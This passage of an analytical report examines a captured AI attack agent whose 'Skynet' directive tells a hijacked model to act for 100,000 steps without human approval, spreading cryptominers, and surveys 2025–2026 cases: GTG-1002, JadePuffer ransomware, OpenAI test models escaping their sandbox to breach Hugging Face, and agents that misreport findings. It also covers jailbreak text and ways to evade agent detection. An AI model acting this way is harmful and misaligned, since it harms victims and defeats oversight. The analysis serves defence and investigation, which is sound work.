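The owner of a hijacked model would probably notice an unusual bill or a busy model server, but couldn't tell from either which servers the agent was attacking. Someone who found a miner on an attacked server would have no reason to suspect that a stranger's AI model was involved. One organisation could suffer both kinds of harm, for instance if the agent broke into its web server and found the key to its AI account there.

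### Skynet mode and the step limit

The operators called one directive "Skynet" mode, presumably after the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. According to Markovic, it allowed the model to use its tools without a person's approval and required it to keep working on its own, finding more servers to infect and installing miners on them.

This directive is meant to keep the agent running without waiting for a person to reply. An agent's software usually stops when the model responds without calling a tool, as it would if it asked "Shall I continue?" The attack would then stall until someone answered, and operators can't watch for questions from an agent that is supposed to run for days.

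A directive to keep going doesn't guarantee that the model will. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026), a test of how well small models use tools, includes a category of failure called "early resignation", in which a model makes at least two successful tool calls and then quits. Software can handle some of these cases by automatically telling the model to continue.

The operators allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval, though nobody has reported a run close to that length. A model that keeps no memory can't reliably count its own steps, so the attackers' software would have to enforce the limit. The software would also have to run each tool without waiting for a person. Symantec had only the text of the request, so it couldn't check whether the software would do either.

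The limit is very high by the standards of research on attack agents. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a test of AI agents on simulated networks, allowed 150 steps for breaking into a website and 500 for moving through the internal network behind it. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes an attacker who used hijacked AI infrastructure to run Strix, an AI agent made for security testing, against a live French online shop, with instructions to continue for more than 2,000 steps without requesting permission. The captured agent's limit is 50 times that number and 200 times the higher limit in *AgentCyberRange*.

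The limit of 100,000 steps was probably meant to let the agent keep running indefinitely. A single break-in is unlikely to need that many, but a program that moves from target to target could use any number.

### Illustration: what 100,000 steps would cost

If the agent used its whole allowance of 100,000 steps, at 20,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per step, it would use 2 billion input tokens and 50 million output tokens. The per-step figures are guesses. Karmakar and Chatterjee give GPT-5's list price in April 2026 as $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At that price the run would cost $3,000, of which $2,500 is for input. With a model priced at $3 and $15 per million, it would cost $6,750.

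Caching, the discount many providers give for repeated text, would lower the bill. If half of each request is the same instructions and tool definitions, and the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for that half, the GPT-5 total falls from $3,000 to $1,875.

The calculation also assumes that the software drops or summarises old history. Otherwise, a request that starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and grows by 500 each step, as in the earlier example, reaches 20,000 tokens after only 20 steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that work for many steps, points out that heavy summarising can let a model that reads only a short text at a time work through a long task. The summary may leave out a detail the agent needs later.

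### Illustration: how long 100,000 steps would take

At ten seconds a step, 100,000 steps take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Ten seconds a call may be too low an estimate. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested agents on simulated networks where they had to break into several machines in turn. The median run with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, took 86 tool calls and 27.4 minutes, or about 19 seconds a call. At that pace, the full allowance would last 22 days. The agent spends some of this time waiting for tools to finish, so a faster model would help only partly.

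Few home servers stay available for 11.6 days without a break. The 5,000 or so more capable Ollama hosts in SentinelOne's data were reachable 87% of the time on average, so such a host would be offline for about a day and a half of that period. The agent would then have to wait or switch to another model.

Running a self-hosted model for 11.6 days would cost roughly $139 on a Mac Studio, a powerful desktop computer. This uses Karmakar and Chatterjee's estimate of $0.50 an hour, which spreads the purchase price over the machine's life. A rented cloud machine would cost $694 at $2.50 an hour, their rate for larger models. Owners who have already bought their machines would notice even less of a cost, since they mostly lose time when they could have used the machine themselves.

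### Illustration: how often a chain of steps succeeds

Suppose a break-in takes 20 steps, and all of them have to work. If each step has a 95% chance of success, independent of the others, the chain succeeds 0.95^20 = 36% of the time. If each step has a 99% chance, the chain succeeds 82% of the time. For the chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to work about 99.5% of the time.

*The Horizon Gap* is named after the problem that a system built around a model may not reliably finish a long job, even when the model can do each step.

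Retries help a great deal. If the software notices each failure and the agent can retry the step once with the same odds, a step's chance of success rises from 95% to 99.75%, and the whole chain succeeds 95% of the time. In practice, a model that has chosen badly may well make the same choice again. Some failures are also permanent, such as when an attempt crashes the service it targeted.

The calculation applies to each target separately, because if the captured agent fails against one server, it can go on to the next. Its plan doesn't require an unbroken chain of 100,000 dependent steps, which would have practically no chance of success even at 99.9% reliability per step.

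### What free computing changes

The full allowance is enough for 5,000 attempts of 20 steps each. At GPT-5's list price without caching, each attempt costs 60 cents. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds in installing a miner, an attacker who pays for the model spends $600 per infected server, which the miner would probably take a very long time to earn back on an ordinary server. At the same success rate, the full allowance on a hijacked model would give the attacker five infected servers for almost nothing.

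An attacker who doesn't pay for the model can also recheck every old target without having to decide whether it's worth the money.

More computing also improves the odds of some attacks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) measured how results change with the amount spent on an agent. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, success rose with both money and tokens, though unevenly. On a separate set of defensive exercises, the runs that cost more weren't necessarily better, and agents often used the extra effort to run more searches after missing the important clue. Free computing therefore helps most on tasks the model can sometimes do, because it allows more attempts.

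Each failed break-in may still alert an owner or get the attacking address blocked. Hijacking the model doesn't reduce this risk, since the traffic comes from the attackers' own modules.

### Would a hijacked home server be good enough?

Most models on open Ollama servers are small. Karmakar and Chatterjee used Ollama, which many thieves look for, to test 16 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks used simple made-up records and eight tools, and didn't involve hacking. The table compares Gemma 4 26B, the best open model overall, with GPT-5.

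| Task | Steps allowed | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 1 | 100% | 80% |
| Using one tool | 2 | 100% | 98% |
| Using a tool's result in a second tool | 4 | 73% | 82% |
| Choosing what to do next from a result | 6 | 53% | 51% |
| Combining sources that may conflict | 8 | 40% | 42% |
| Planning ahead while keeping to fixed conditions | 10 | 0% | 10% |

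The differences in the third to fifth rows are too small to show which model is better. The best open model on planning was the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3, but its 16% isn't clearly different from GPT-5's 10%. These "long" tasks allowed only ten steps.

These results are less discouraging for an attacker because the agent splits the work between the model and its modules. If one module carries out most of a break-in, the model mainly has to choose that module and read its result, which small models can often do. Using a password stolen from one system to get into another is more like the tasks in the bottom rows.

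Ready-made tools don't always make a job easier, though. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested two open models on 729 office-software tasks. Gemma 4 31B succeeded on 23.4% of them with a set of ready-made tools and on 46.1% when it could type commands directly. Qwen 3.6 27B's success rate rose from 31.9% to 54.5% with the same change. The captured agent has a tool for running commands on remote machines, so a capable model wouldn't be confined to the other 73 tools. But a small model would probably get many attacks wrong if it had to write them itself, so the modules should help it.

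The gap is wider on realistic command-line work. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports that the best systems completed 87.4% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which include setting up systems and repairing code. The best models with fewer than 10 billion parameters completed 28.8%.

Each model then had 32 attempts at every task. Tmax-9B, a small model trained for this kind of work, solved an average of 31.5% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in a single attempt, but 61.8% at least once in 32 attempts. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, solved about the same share, 62.3%, in a single attempt. An attacker who pays nothing for attempts could therefore get much more out of a small model than its usual score suggests. However, each attempt in the experiment began on a fresh copy of the machine, and a real server doesn't reset itself after a failed break-in. The experiment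 more closely resembles trying the same attack on many similar servers.

Small models were also worse at recognising when they had succeeded. Suvarna and colleagues had models choose the most promising of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B for each task. GLM-5.2 chose a successful attempt on 44.0% of the tasks and Tmax-9B on 37.2%; a perfect judge would have done so on 56.2%. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes, though only one had worked.

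Attackers can partly avoid this problem because ordinary code can check many of the results they care about, such as whether a miner is running or whether a copied database contains anything. Nobody outside the operators' group knows whether the captured agent includes such checks.

Small models are also improving. *K2-Horizon* (2026), published in November, introduced open models with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters that lead others of similar size on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on tests of tool use. Attackers can install one on an open Ollama server themselves, since these servers let visitors add models.

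The best open models are now capable at security work. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared 26 models on a security benchmark and let them take as many turns as they needed. The two best open models matched or beat the two strongest closed ones, and one of them did so at less than a tenth of the cost. But models like these usually need far more memory than a home computer has, so a thief is more likely to reach one through a company's server or a paid account.

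An open company gateway would be much more useful than a home server for the harder parts of the plan. The request also contained text meant to stop commercial models from refusing, so the operators evidently hoped to reach some of them.

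## October 2026: what Symantec claimed, what the press reported and what is unproven

Symantec's researchers said that none of the agent's techniques was novel, Poireault reported, and that the important thing was their combination in a single agent that directs itself. They argued that this lowers the skill other attackers would need for a broad campaign, because "an operator can hand the model a goal and let it work". They concluded that the activity "marks a shift in how attackers are using AI", because the operators had built a model into an attack tool and let it direct the attack, whereas earlier attackers had tried to trick public chatbots into misbehaving.

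### Does the agent lower the skill an attacker needs?

This is plausible because a beginner can download a scanner or a ready-made attack but may not know what to do with the results, and the captured agent leaves that decision to the model.

The operators still had to write or collect 74 tools, though. A less skilled attacker would benefit only if the operators sold or shared the agent, or if somebody else released one like it. No one has reported a sale. Free toolkits such as HexStrike AI had made this kind of work easier before Symantec caught the agent.

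The capture doesn't show how well a beginner would do with the agent. Finding out would require watching unskilled people use it, or catching an attacker who had succeeded with it and plainly couldn't have done so without it.

### Is it a shift?

Symantec had been expecting attackers to use agents. Symantec's *AI*, a blog post written after OpenAI launched its Operator agent in January 2025, describes a test of whether an agent could carry out an attack from start to finish with little human help. The researchers began by asking Operator to find the name and email address of the person who held a particular job in their own organisation. Operator was a general-purpose commercial product, whereas the attackers behind the captured agent had built their own attack software and needed only a model to run it.

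Attackers had started doing this before the summer, so the capture is further evidence of an existing trend. The visitor who brought HexStrike AI to a decoy in March and the developer of VAPT in June were earlier examples. The plan for the agent to keep finding models and victims without a person's approval is newer, and Clark didn't report it in VAPT.

The contrast with tricking chatbots is also less clear than Symantec suggested. The captured request contained several layers of text meant to override the safety controls of commercial models, so the operators were still trying to trick a model, and had automated the attempt.

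### The three earlier runs

Symantec hasn't confirmed that the agent took over any real server, a company spokeswoman told The Register, a technology news site, for an article of 24 October, according to Antipov. Her statement wasn't a retraction, because Antipov had written a day earlier that nobody had confirmed a successful break-in.

The request that reached the decoy did include a record of three earlier runs, in which the agent looked for weaknesses in a legitimate training platform and found none it could use. Antipov's later article added that this record might have encouraged the model to continue the task. The record can therefore be read as a history of earlier runs or as encouragement to the model.

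The record may be genuine, because an agent that switches to a new model has to send it the history of its work. If the agent did switch, another model had done the planning, and the attackers' software had already carried out some of that model's choices, at least for scanning. The operators may have hijacked that model too, in which case its owner was a real victim, or they may have used their own while testing.

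The significance of the three failures depends on the training platform, which Antipov doesn't name. Some security training sites provide machines with deliberate flaws for students to find, like the Hack The Box labs whose address range VAPT's operator used. An agent that found nothing on such a machine would be poor, or would have had a poor model. But a training platform may also be an ordinary website that sells courses. Its owner would presumably have fixed the obvious flaws, so three failures there would mean little.

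The operators may also have invented the record, perhaps hoping that a model would be more willing to continue a job than to start one. A model can't check whether the history in a request ever happened. If the record is invented, the capture contains no evidence that any of the tools had ever run, and the 74 definitions might describe software that was unfinished or never written.

The operators may have invented the three failures because an unsuccessful search leaves the model with something to continue, and a training platform looks like a harmless target. They could also have saved a genuine record from an early test and attached it to every first request, which would make both readings partly right.

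The platform's owner could probably settle the matter by checking whether its server logs show the three scans. Nobody has reported such a check.

### Was the agent autonomous?

The evidence is different for each of four claims about an agent: that it was instructed to act alone, that its software can do so, that it has completed a run, and that a run harmed someone. Each claim can be true even if the later ones are false.

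**Instructions to act alone.** The capture shows these clearly. Symantec has the text of the Skynet directive and the allowance of 100,000 steps.

It is uncertain who wrote the text. Clark couldn't rule out a legitimate purpose for VAPT, and a student or professional tester might also give an agent a silly name. But testers don't normally install cryptocurrency miners or control botnets. A prankster who had recognised the decoy could have sent a fake, using a language model to write the 74 tool definitions in a few minutes. Still, a criminal seems much more likely, given how many people look for open models to use.

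The evidence that the software could act alone is indirect. Somebody sent the decoy a long request in the right format, with definitions that a program could use. If the record of earlier runs is genuine, the scanning tools worked. There is no such evidence that the tools for breaking into servers, copying databases or controlling a botnet worked, because their code never reached the decoy.

The operators probably had some working software, because the loop that passes a model's choices to tools is short and easy to write, and many attack tools are free. It's harder to say whether the software could run for days, recover from errors and switch to another model if it lost access to the first.

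The decoy didn't record a run of the agent. A run would consist of many requests, each containing the results of the previous action, and the decoy received only one request. The three earlier runs, even if genuine, don't prove that the agent acted on its own, because a person may have approved every step.

Researchers can sometimes tell from timing whether a person is involved. In its November report on a US retailer, Symantec judged from the pauses between commands that a person was probably relaying an AI tool's output. This method doesn't work on a single request, because there are no pauses to measure.

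A decoy that imitates a target is better suited to recording an agent's run than one that imitates a model. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a project described on the forum LessWrong, set up servers with weak passwords and made them visible to the search engines Shodan and Censys. It looked for AI attackers by timing their commands and by planting text that a language model might obey but an ordinary script would ignore. Planted text might not work on every agent, and VAPT's instructions guarded against it. If the captured agent were active and attacked one of these decoys, researchers could at least watch how it behaved over many steps.

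The capture shows no harm to a real victim. Other attackers have used hijacked models against real targets, including the French online shop that Zenity described. This makes it more plausible that the captured agent could have been used in the same way, but it isn't evidence that it was. The lack of a known victim also isn't strong evidence that the agent harmed no one, since the decoy couldn't record the agent's other activity.

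The capture therefore proves that the operators intended to build an autonomous attacker, and makes it likely that they had at least some of the software. Symantec's statement that the hijacked model "plans and drives the attack", which Markovic quoted, accurately describes the design. But no real model is known to have planned or driven an attack for this agent, except perhaps in three unsuccessful scans.

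### How the press reported it

Several news articles were more careful in the text than in the headline. Poireault's article in Infosecurity Magazine, published the same day as Symantec's report, repeatedly described what the operators had designed the agent to do and mentioned that the decoy hadn't run the tools. Its headline was a little stronger, describing the agent as "hijacking models". Markovic's article in Help Net Security, published two days later, quoted Symantec's wording that the agent "is instructed to" scan and steal, but its headline stated without qualification that hackers hijack exposed models to launch cyberattacks.

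The Decoder, a German site that covers AI, went further, writing in its headline that the agent hijacked models "to launch self-sustaining cyberattacks". The agent is not known to have started any attack.

Le Fil IA's *Un agent IA en « mode Skynet » détourne des modèles* (2026) is a French summary of The Decoder's article. AI agents wrote it, and the site published it without human review. It attributes the name "Skynet mode" to the specialist press, but Markovic reported that the operators used the name themselves. The summary also says the attacks are harder to trace because the requests seem to come from legitimate infrastructure. This is true of requests sent to a model provider with a stolen key, but not of the attacks on servers, which would come from the attackers' own modules.

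On 26 October the technology site TechRadar called the agent "rogue" in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026). A subheading in the article described the agent as "recruiting other agents" to mine cryptocurrency. "Rogue" usually describes an AI that acts against the wishes of the people in charge of it, but the captured agent would have been doing what its operators told it to do. The plan also doesn't involve recruiting other agents, since the agent would look for models, which aren't agents by themselves.

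The Russian site SecurityLab published two of Antipov's articles under dramatic headlines. The 23 October headline said that someone had let an AI agent off the leash to infect servers, and the 27 October headline said that neural networks had begun forming gangs and hacking everything without human help. Symantec had described one agent that borrows a model to make its decisions, and nothing in the accounts of its report suggests that several AI systems were cooperating. Despite their headlines, both articles said there was no evidence of a successful attack, and the second is one of the more detailed accounts of the case.

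On 29 October, five days after The Register's article, the Norwegian technology publication Digi published *«Skynet»-agent kaprer KI-modeller og kan utføre 100.000 steg helt uten mennesker* (Knudsen, 2026). The article said that the agent was now ravaging the internet and that Symantec had named it Skynet. The second claim is mistaken, though the mistake is easy to make because Symantec used the word in the web address of its report. The operators had used it only for one directive.

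All this coverage relies on Symantec's report and its spokeswoman, so the number of articles is not further evidence that the agent worked.

### Can anyone check Symantec's account?

Symantec, which is owned by Broadcom, sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in people worrying about new attacks. Its November 2025 paper on AI in cyberattacks begins with the threats and then turns to the company's own defensive technology (Symantec, 2025). Most of the companies that run AI decoys have a similar commercial interest.

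This is a reason to check Symantec's claims, but only a weak reason to think it invented the capture. The company volunteered that the techniques were old, and its spokeswoman said that no takeover of a real server had been confirmed. A company that only wanted to frighten customers would probably have said less about both points.

Symantec could best answer doubts about its motives by letting other people examine the evidence. It could publish the captured request, or technical indicators such as the addresses that contacted the decoy and digital fingerprints of the mining script. Neither Poireault nor Antipov mentions Symantec publishing any of these, and it is unclear whether it has.

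Zenity Labs published more evidence in its report on similar visitors than Symantec did. On 19 March 2026, somebody connected what appeared to be Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to a Zenity decoy that imitated a LiteLLM gateway. The request was labelled as coming from Codex, but a sender can fake that label, so Zenity's researchers ran Codex against their own servers and compared the requests. The structure matched, including the field names and message order, and the researchers published examples of what they had compared. The same method might identify the software behind the agent Symantec caught, if the operators had adapted an existing agent.

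Symantec has good reason not to publish the whole request, because other criminals could copy the instructions and tool definitions. But it could share the request privately with people who are able to check it.

The companies that run commercial models are probably best placed to investigate. The operators had prepared text for those models, and if they reached any through a stolen key or an open gateway, the provider would have received the same instructions as the decoy. A provider could search any records it still had for distinctive phrases from those instructions. A match would show that the operators had used the agent with a real model, and the requests that followed might show what it had done.

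The mining script could also give researchers a rough idea of how many machines were infected, if it contains a wallet address. Antipov reported that the script could switch between four mining pools, which are services that combine the work of many miners and share out the earnings. Monero hides how much money a wallet holds, but many pools let anyone with the wallet's address look up how much computing power is mining for it. Researchers would still have to show that the script and the agent belonged to the same people.

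As of early December 2026, apparently no independent source has confirmed that anyone has seen the captured agent in use, and nobody is known to have attributed it to a person, group or country. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, says in its title that attacks using AI agents have crossed "a significant threshold". That agrees with Symantec's view of the general trend but doesn't show whether this particular agent ever worked.

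## November 2025 to November 2026: AI agents in attacks on real targets

AI agents have harmed real organisations, though nobody has shown that the one Symantec caught did so. Anthropic published the first large case in November 2025, and investigators found many more in the summer of 2026. Investigators have had more trouble establishing how much the agents did alone, because most saw only the commands that reached a victim and had to infer who or what had chosen them.

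### GTG-1002: an agent that waited for approval

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

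The operators connected Claude to free security-testing tools through MCP servers. Their own software divided each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own, gave the jobs to several copies of Claude, and tracked the results. The operators also deceived Claude about who they were and what the work was for.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps: going from scanning to breaking in, using stolen passwords to get further, and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to 10 minutes. In another, a database theft, Claude worked two to six hours and the operator five to 20 minutes. The operator's share of the working time in these examples was therefore about 1% to 14%.

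A person who does little of the work can still have most of the control over an attack. An operator who spent two minutes reading Claude's findings could have stopped the attack by withholding approval. The captured agent's operators wanted to remove such approvals. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a later Anthropic study (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), added that Claude had gathered and compressed tens of thousands of a victim's records, but that a person directed the final download.

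Anthropic could read the requests to Claude, so it had better evidence than most investigators. At peak times several requests arrived each second, faster than any person could have typed them. But Anthropic couldn't see what the operators did outside Claude, so people may have done more of the work than it estimated. It also didn't name the victims, so outsiders can't easily check its account.

Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The developer of VAPT later dealt with the same problem by using ordinary code to evaluate each attempt.

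### 10 May 2026: a database copied in two minutes

Sysdig recorded its first intrusion by an AI agent on 10 May 2026. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) reports that the attacker used a known flaw to enter a server running marimo, a program for writing and running code in a web browser. The attacker copied two cloud credentials from the server, used them to fetch a key to another machine, and from there copied an internal database.

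The timestamps cover about 69 minutes from the first connection to the last copy, though Clark gave the total time as under an hour. Most of the 69 minutes passed between stealing the cloud credentials and using them. The final stage, searching the second machine and copying the database, took 113 seconds.

Clark argued that a language model wrote the commands in that final stage. The commands put markers between results and shortened long output, which is useful if a model has to read everything at once. One group of commands began with a Chinese comment meaning "See what else we can do". The attacker also found a database password in a file and used it in the commands that followed.

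Clark also thought a model had guessed the names of the six database tables the attacker copied, since nothing on the machine identified the application. This argument is weaker, because the attacker had requested a list of the tables eight seconds before copying the first one and could have taken the names from it. Choosing from the list that quickly still suggests software, but a conventional script could do it by searching for promising words.

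The pace is also less conclusive than Clark suggested. Clark called it sub-second in places, but also said the attacker sent a group of commands about every ten seconds. A person with prepared commands could keep up the ten-second pace, though it would be much harder for someone reading each result and improvising. Clark's case relies on several signs appearing together.

Clark claimed only that an agent ran the part of the attack after the break-in, and didn't identify the model. The report doesn't name a victim or say whether the machines belonged to a customer or were decoys, so this case is better evidence of what an agent can do than of actual harm.

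### JadePuffer: ransomware with a lost key

Ransomware makes a victim's data unusable so that the attacker can demand payment for restoring it. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), published on 1 July, described what Sysdig believes was the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. Sysdig calls the operator JadePuffer.

The agent first broke into a server running Langflow, which people use to build AI applications. It searched that server for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, and keys, including API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. It then attacked a second server, where a company kept a live database and the settings for its other software.

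The first server was probably a Sysdig decoy. Clark said the agent saved a file "inside the jail", meaning a closed-off part of a system, and responded to text planted for it. Clark described the second server as the victim's production machine. If this is right, Sysdig watched the attack on the victim from the attacker's side, by seeing the commands that passed through the decoy.

Those commands encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. The agent then deleted whole databases. It had displayed the encryption key once without saving it or sending it anywhere, so Clark concluded that the victim couldn't recover the configurations even by paying. The attackers' software might have kept the key in a log of the agent's output, but nothing suggests that anyone planned for this.

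The Bitcoin payment address appears as an example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a working wallet with 737 transactions, and Clark couldn't rule out that it belonged to the operator. If the model did just copy the address from its training data, the operator destroyed a company's data and had no way to collect the ransom.

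The best evidence that the agent worked alone is how it corrected a mistake. It created an administrator account on the second server, but the login failed. Within 31 seconds it sent a 15-line program that deleted the account and created a new one in a way that avoided the probable cause of the failure. The next login worked. A person would need longer to read the error and write the correction, and an ordinary script wouldn't usually contain a fix for such a specific fault. Clark found similar corrections elsewhere among more than 600 sets of commands.

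The operator's part is less clear. The agent connected to the victim's database with an administrator's password. Sysdig never saw where the agent got the password and couldn't see its instructions, so the operator may have supplied the password and chosen the victim. The notes to *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an August episode of the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, mention a threat actor's direction as well as the agent. "From start to finish" therefore describes how the agent carried out the attack and leaves open who planned it.

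JadePuffer returned within weeks. On 20 July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* that the new campaign used ENCFORGE, a program built to destroy the files that make up AI models.

### July 2026: the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its internal network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing machines. The agents then collected credentials and spread to several groups of internal machines over a weekend.

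The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets, and was still checking whether they had reached customers' data. The log of the agents' actions contained more than 17,000 events.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported on 21 July that OpenAI had traced the intrusion to its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing them internally with deliberately reduced safeguards. Hugging Face hadn't known which model was behind the attack, and had wrongly suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards the attacker had defeated or an open model without restrictions.

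Biasini (2026), of the network company Cisco's security research group, Talos, later wrote in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* that the models escaped OpenAI's closed test environment, found real weaknesses and linked them together, and broke into Hugging Face's live systems to reach their objective.

This case had a real victim but no criminal operator, because OpenAI was running its own models. It is probably the best evidence that agents can carry out a long intrusion without a person directing each step. Axios reported tens of thousands of automated actions in total, which makes the captured agent's limit of 100,000 steps seem more realistic. But those actions came from many agents running on some of the strongest models in the world. An operator who depends on open Ollama servers would usually have far fewer agents and much weaker models.

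It also shows how little a victim can learn from its records about the people behind an agent. Hugging Face correctly recognised within days that it was dealing with agents, but couldn't tell whether they were part of a laboratory test or a crime.

The company analysed the log with its own AI agents, and said this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack data. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines.

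### September 2026: an attack on a US retailer

Three weeks after its report on the captured agent, Symantec published an account of a break-in at an American retailer. This time it had the commands from a real attack, and it concluded that a person was still passing them on from the AI.

The attackers became active on the retailer's web server on 21 September 2026, ran a few commands to look around, then stopped for about 12 hours. When they resumed on 22 September, somebody was apparently typing by hand. Symantec counted three typing errors in 110 separate actions, and the attacker corrected each one within seconds. The commands averaged about 45 characters. Security software blocked every malicious program the attackers tried to start, including one they tried five times in 20 minutes.

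On 23 September the attackers sent around 50 long scripts in about two hours. The median script had more than 500 characters, and none contained a typing error. Each one ran several checks, labelled the results and limited the length of its output. Some began with comments that proposed an explanation, referred to earlier results and revised a previous conclusion. People don't often write that much in a command they will use once. In one script, the writer noted that a connection used for earlier tests was known to give false successes, so the tests had to be repeated from another machine.

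The attackers used a component of the retailer's network-monitoring software to run commands on a second server about ten minutes after they first queried the software. None of the techniques was new, but Symantec thought the attackers had found and used an unfamiliar route unusually quickly.

Symantec had high confidence that the attackers used AI, but only moderate confidence that a person was relaying its output. The second judgement depends mainly on timing. The attackers sent scripts at irregular intervals, never less than seven seconds apart, and paused for two to eight minutes before changing strategy. This would fit a person who copied each result into an AI tool, waited for an answer and pasted the next script into the server.

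The timing could also fit a slow agent. In the *RangeFactory* tests, agents took about 19 seconds per tool call, so a minimum gap of seven seconds doesn't rule out automation. A model might also need several minutes to work through a hard problem. The average gap is stronger evidence against automation, because 50 scripts in two hours is only one every 2.4 minutes.

The attackers seem to have had AI before they typed commands by hand, although the report's title, *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer*, suggests that it came in after people got stuck. Symantec found similar labelled scripts on three of the retailer's database servers from 18 September, before the hand-typed commands. The attackers may have typed by hand despite having AI, or different members of the group may have worked in different ways. The comments disappeared between 19 and 22 September and came back in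 another style, which Symantec thought might mean that the attackers had used more than one model. A more skilled colleague could also have taken over on 23 September and brought the AI tool along.

The attackers were active on the web server and at least six others. They stole credentials for the company's network and searched for passwords in scripts connected to its tills, but Symantec saw no theft of customer data and no ransomware. Symantec thought the attackers probably wanted money. It also found overlapping files and infrastructure in attacks on a securities firm in July and another organisation in August, so the same group may have been responsible. Neither of those attacks showed signs of AI use.

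### How investigators tell an agent from a person

Investigators are trying to determine whether a model wrote the commands and, separately, whether a person passed them on. The retailer's attackers left good evidence about who or what wrote the commands in the text of their scripts. Comments and labelled results are much less useful for determining whether a person was involved in passing them on, because they look the same whether software sends the script or a person pastes it.

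Most of the signs also have other explanations.

| Sign | Case | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that reason about earlier results | Retailer, JadePuffer | A model wrote the command | An unusually talkative programmer |
| Labelled and shortened results | Retailer, May intrusion | A model will read the results | A carefully written script |
| Several operations a second | GTG-1002 | No person is typing | Any automated program |
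| A correct fix for an unexpected fault within seconds | JadePuffer | A model reads errors and responds alone | A fix prepared in advance |
| A response to text planted for a model | JadePuffer | A model has read the text | A person who has read it |
| Long pauses before a change of plan | Retailer | A person is involved | A slow model |

JadePuffer's 31-second correction is more convincing evidence of an AI agent than the pace of the May intrusion, because it combined speed with adaptation. Either one alone is weak evidence, since criminals have used fast scripts for decades and people also adapt, but the combination is harder to explain without an agent.

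An attacker who knew these signs could hide some of them, for example by using software to delete comments from each command before sending it or to add random delays. People could also make their own work look automated by adding labels and comments, though most criminals probably have little reason to.

Attacks are easiest to investigate when investigators can also see which model was used and how. Anthropic had the prompts for GTG-1002, and OpenAI could identify its own models. Symantec, by contrast, had the captured agent's prompt but no commands from a run.

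### Unit 42's cases

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a series of cases in the second half of 2026. In August, it warned that the first waves of attacks using AI agents had arrived and that organisations weren't ready for the next ones (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*).

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who used autonomous agents to breach a company's network within hours. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the attack took under ten hours and would previously have taken weeks. The figure of weeks is an estimate of how long people would have taken, so it is less certain than the ten hours.

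Unit 42's *Next Exploit Opportunities* (2026), published the same day as Symantec's report on the captured agent, described one attacker who bypassed an AI system's safety controls and used it to coordinate credential theft, plan telephone fraud and copy databases. Unit 42 described the AI as helping to plan and carry out the work, which left more for the attacker to do than the captured agent's design would.

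A larger campaign involved Cairn, an open-source framework for building AI agents. Unit 42 published *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) on 12 November, the same day as Symantec's report on the retailer. According to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026), human operators ran 25 operations in August and September against at least 19 organisations. They gained access or retrieved data at ten of the organisations, though Unit 42 couldn't match every operation to a target.

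This is one of the clearest cases of harm to several victims. It also shows how loosely people use "autonomous". Unit 42 used the term in its title, but EconoTimes attributed the operations to human operators. Both can be accurate if people started each operation and the agents carried out most of the steps.

*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), published on 24 November, described several more campaigns. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, reported that there were more than ten of them between July and September, against governments and organisations in logistics, hospitality, manufacturing, agriculture and education. In every case the attackers first used a vulnerable website to plant a web shell, a hidden page that lets an outsider run commands on the server, and then handed the attack to an agent. The attackers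 used standard tools, and their agents left recognisable traces, including section headings and notes on reasoning, much like those Symantec found at the retailer.

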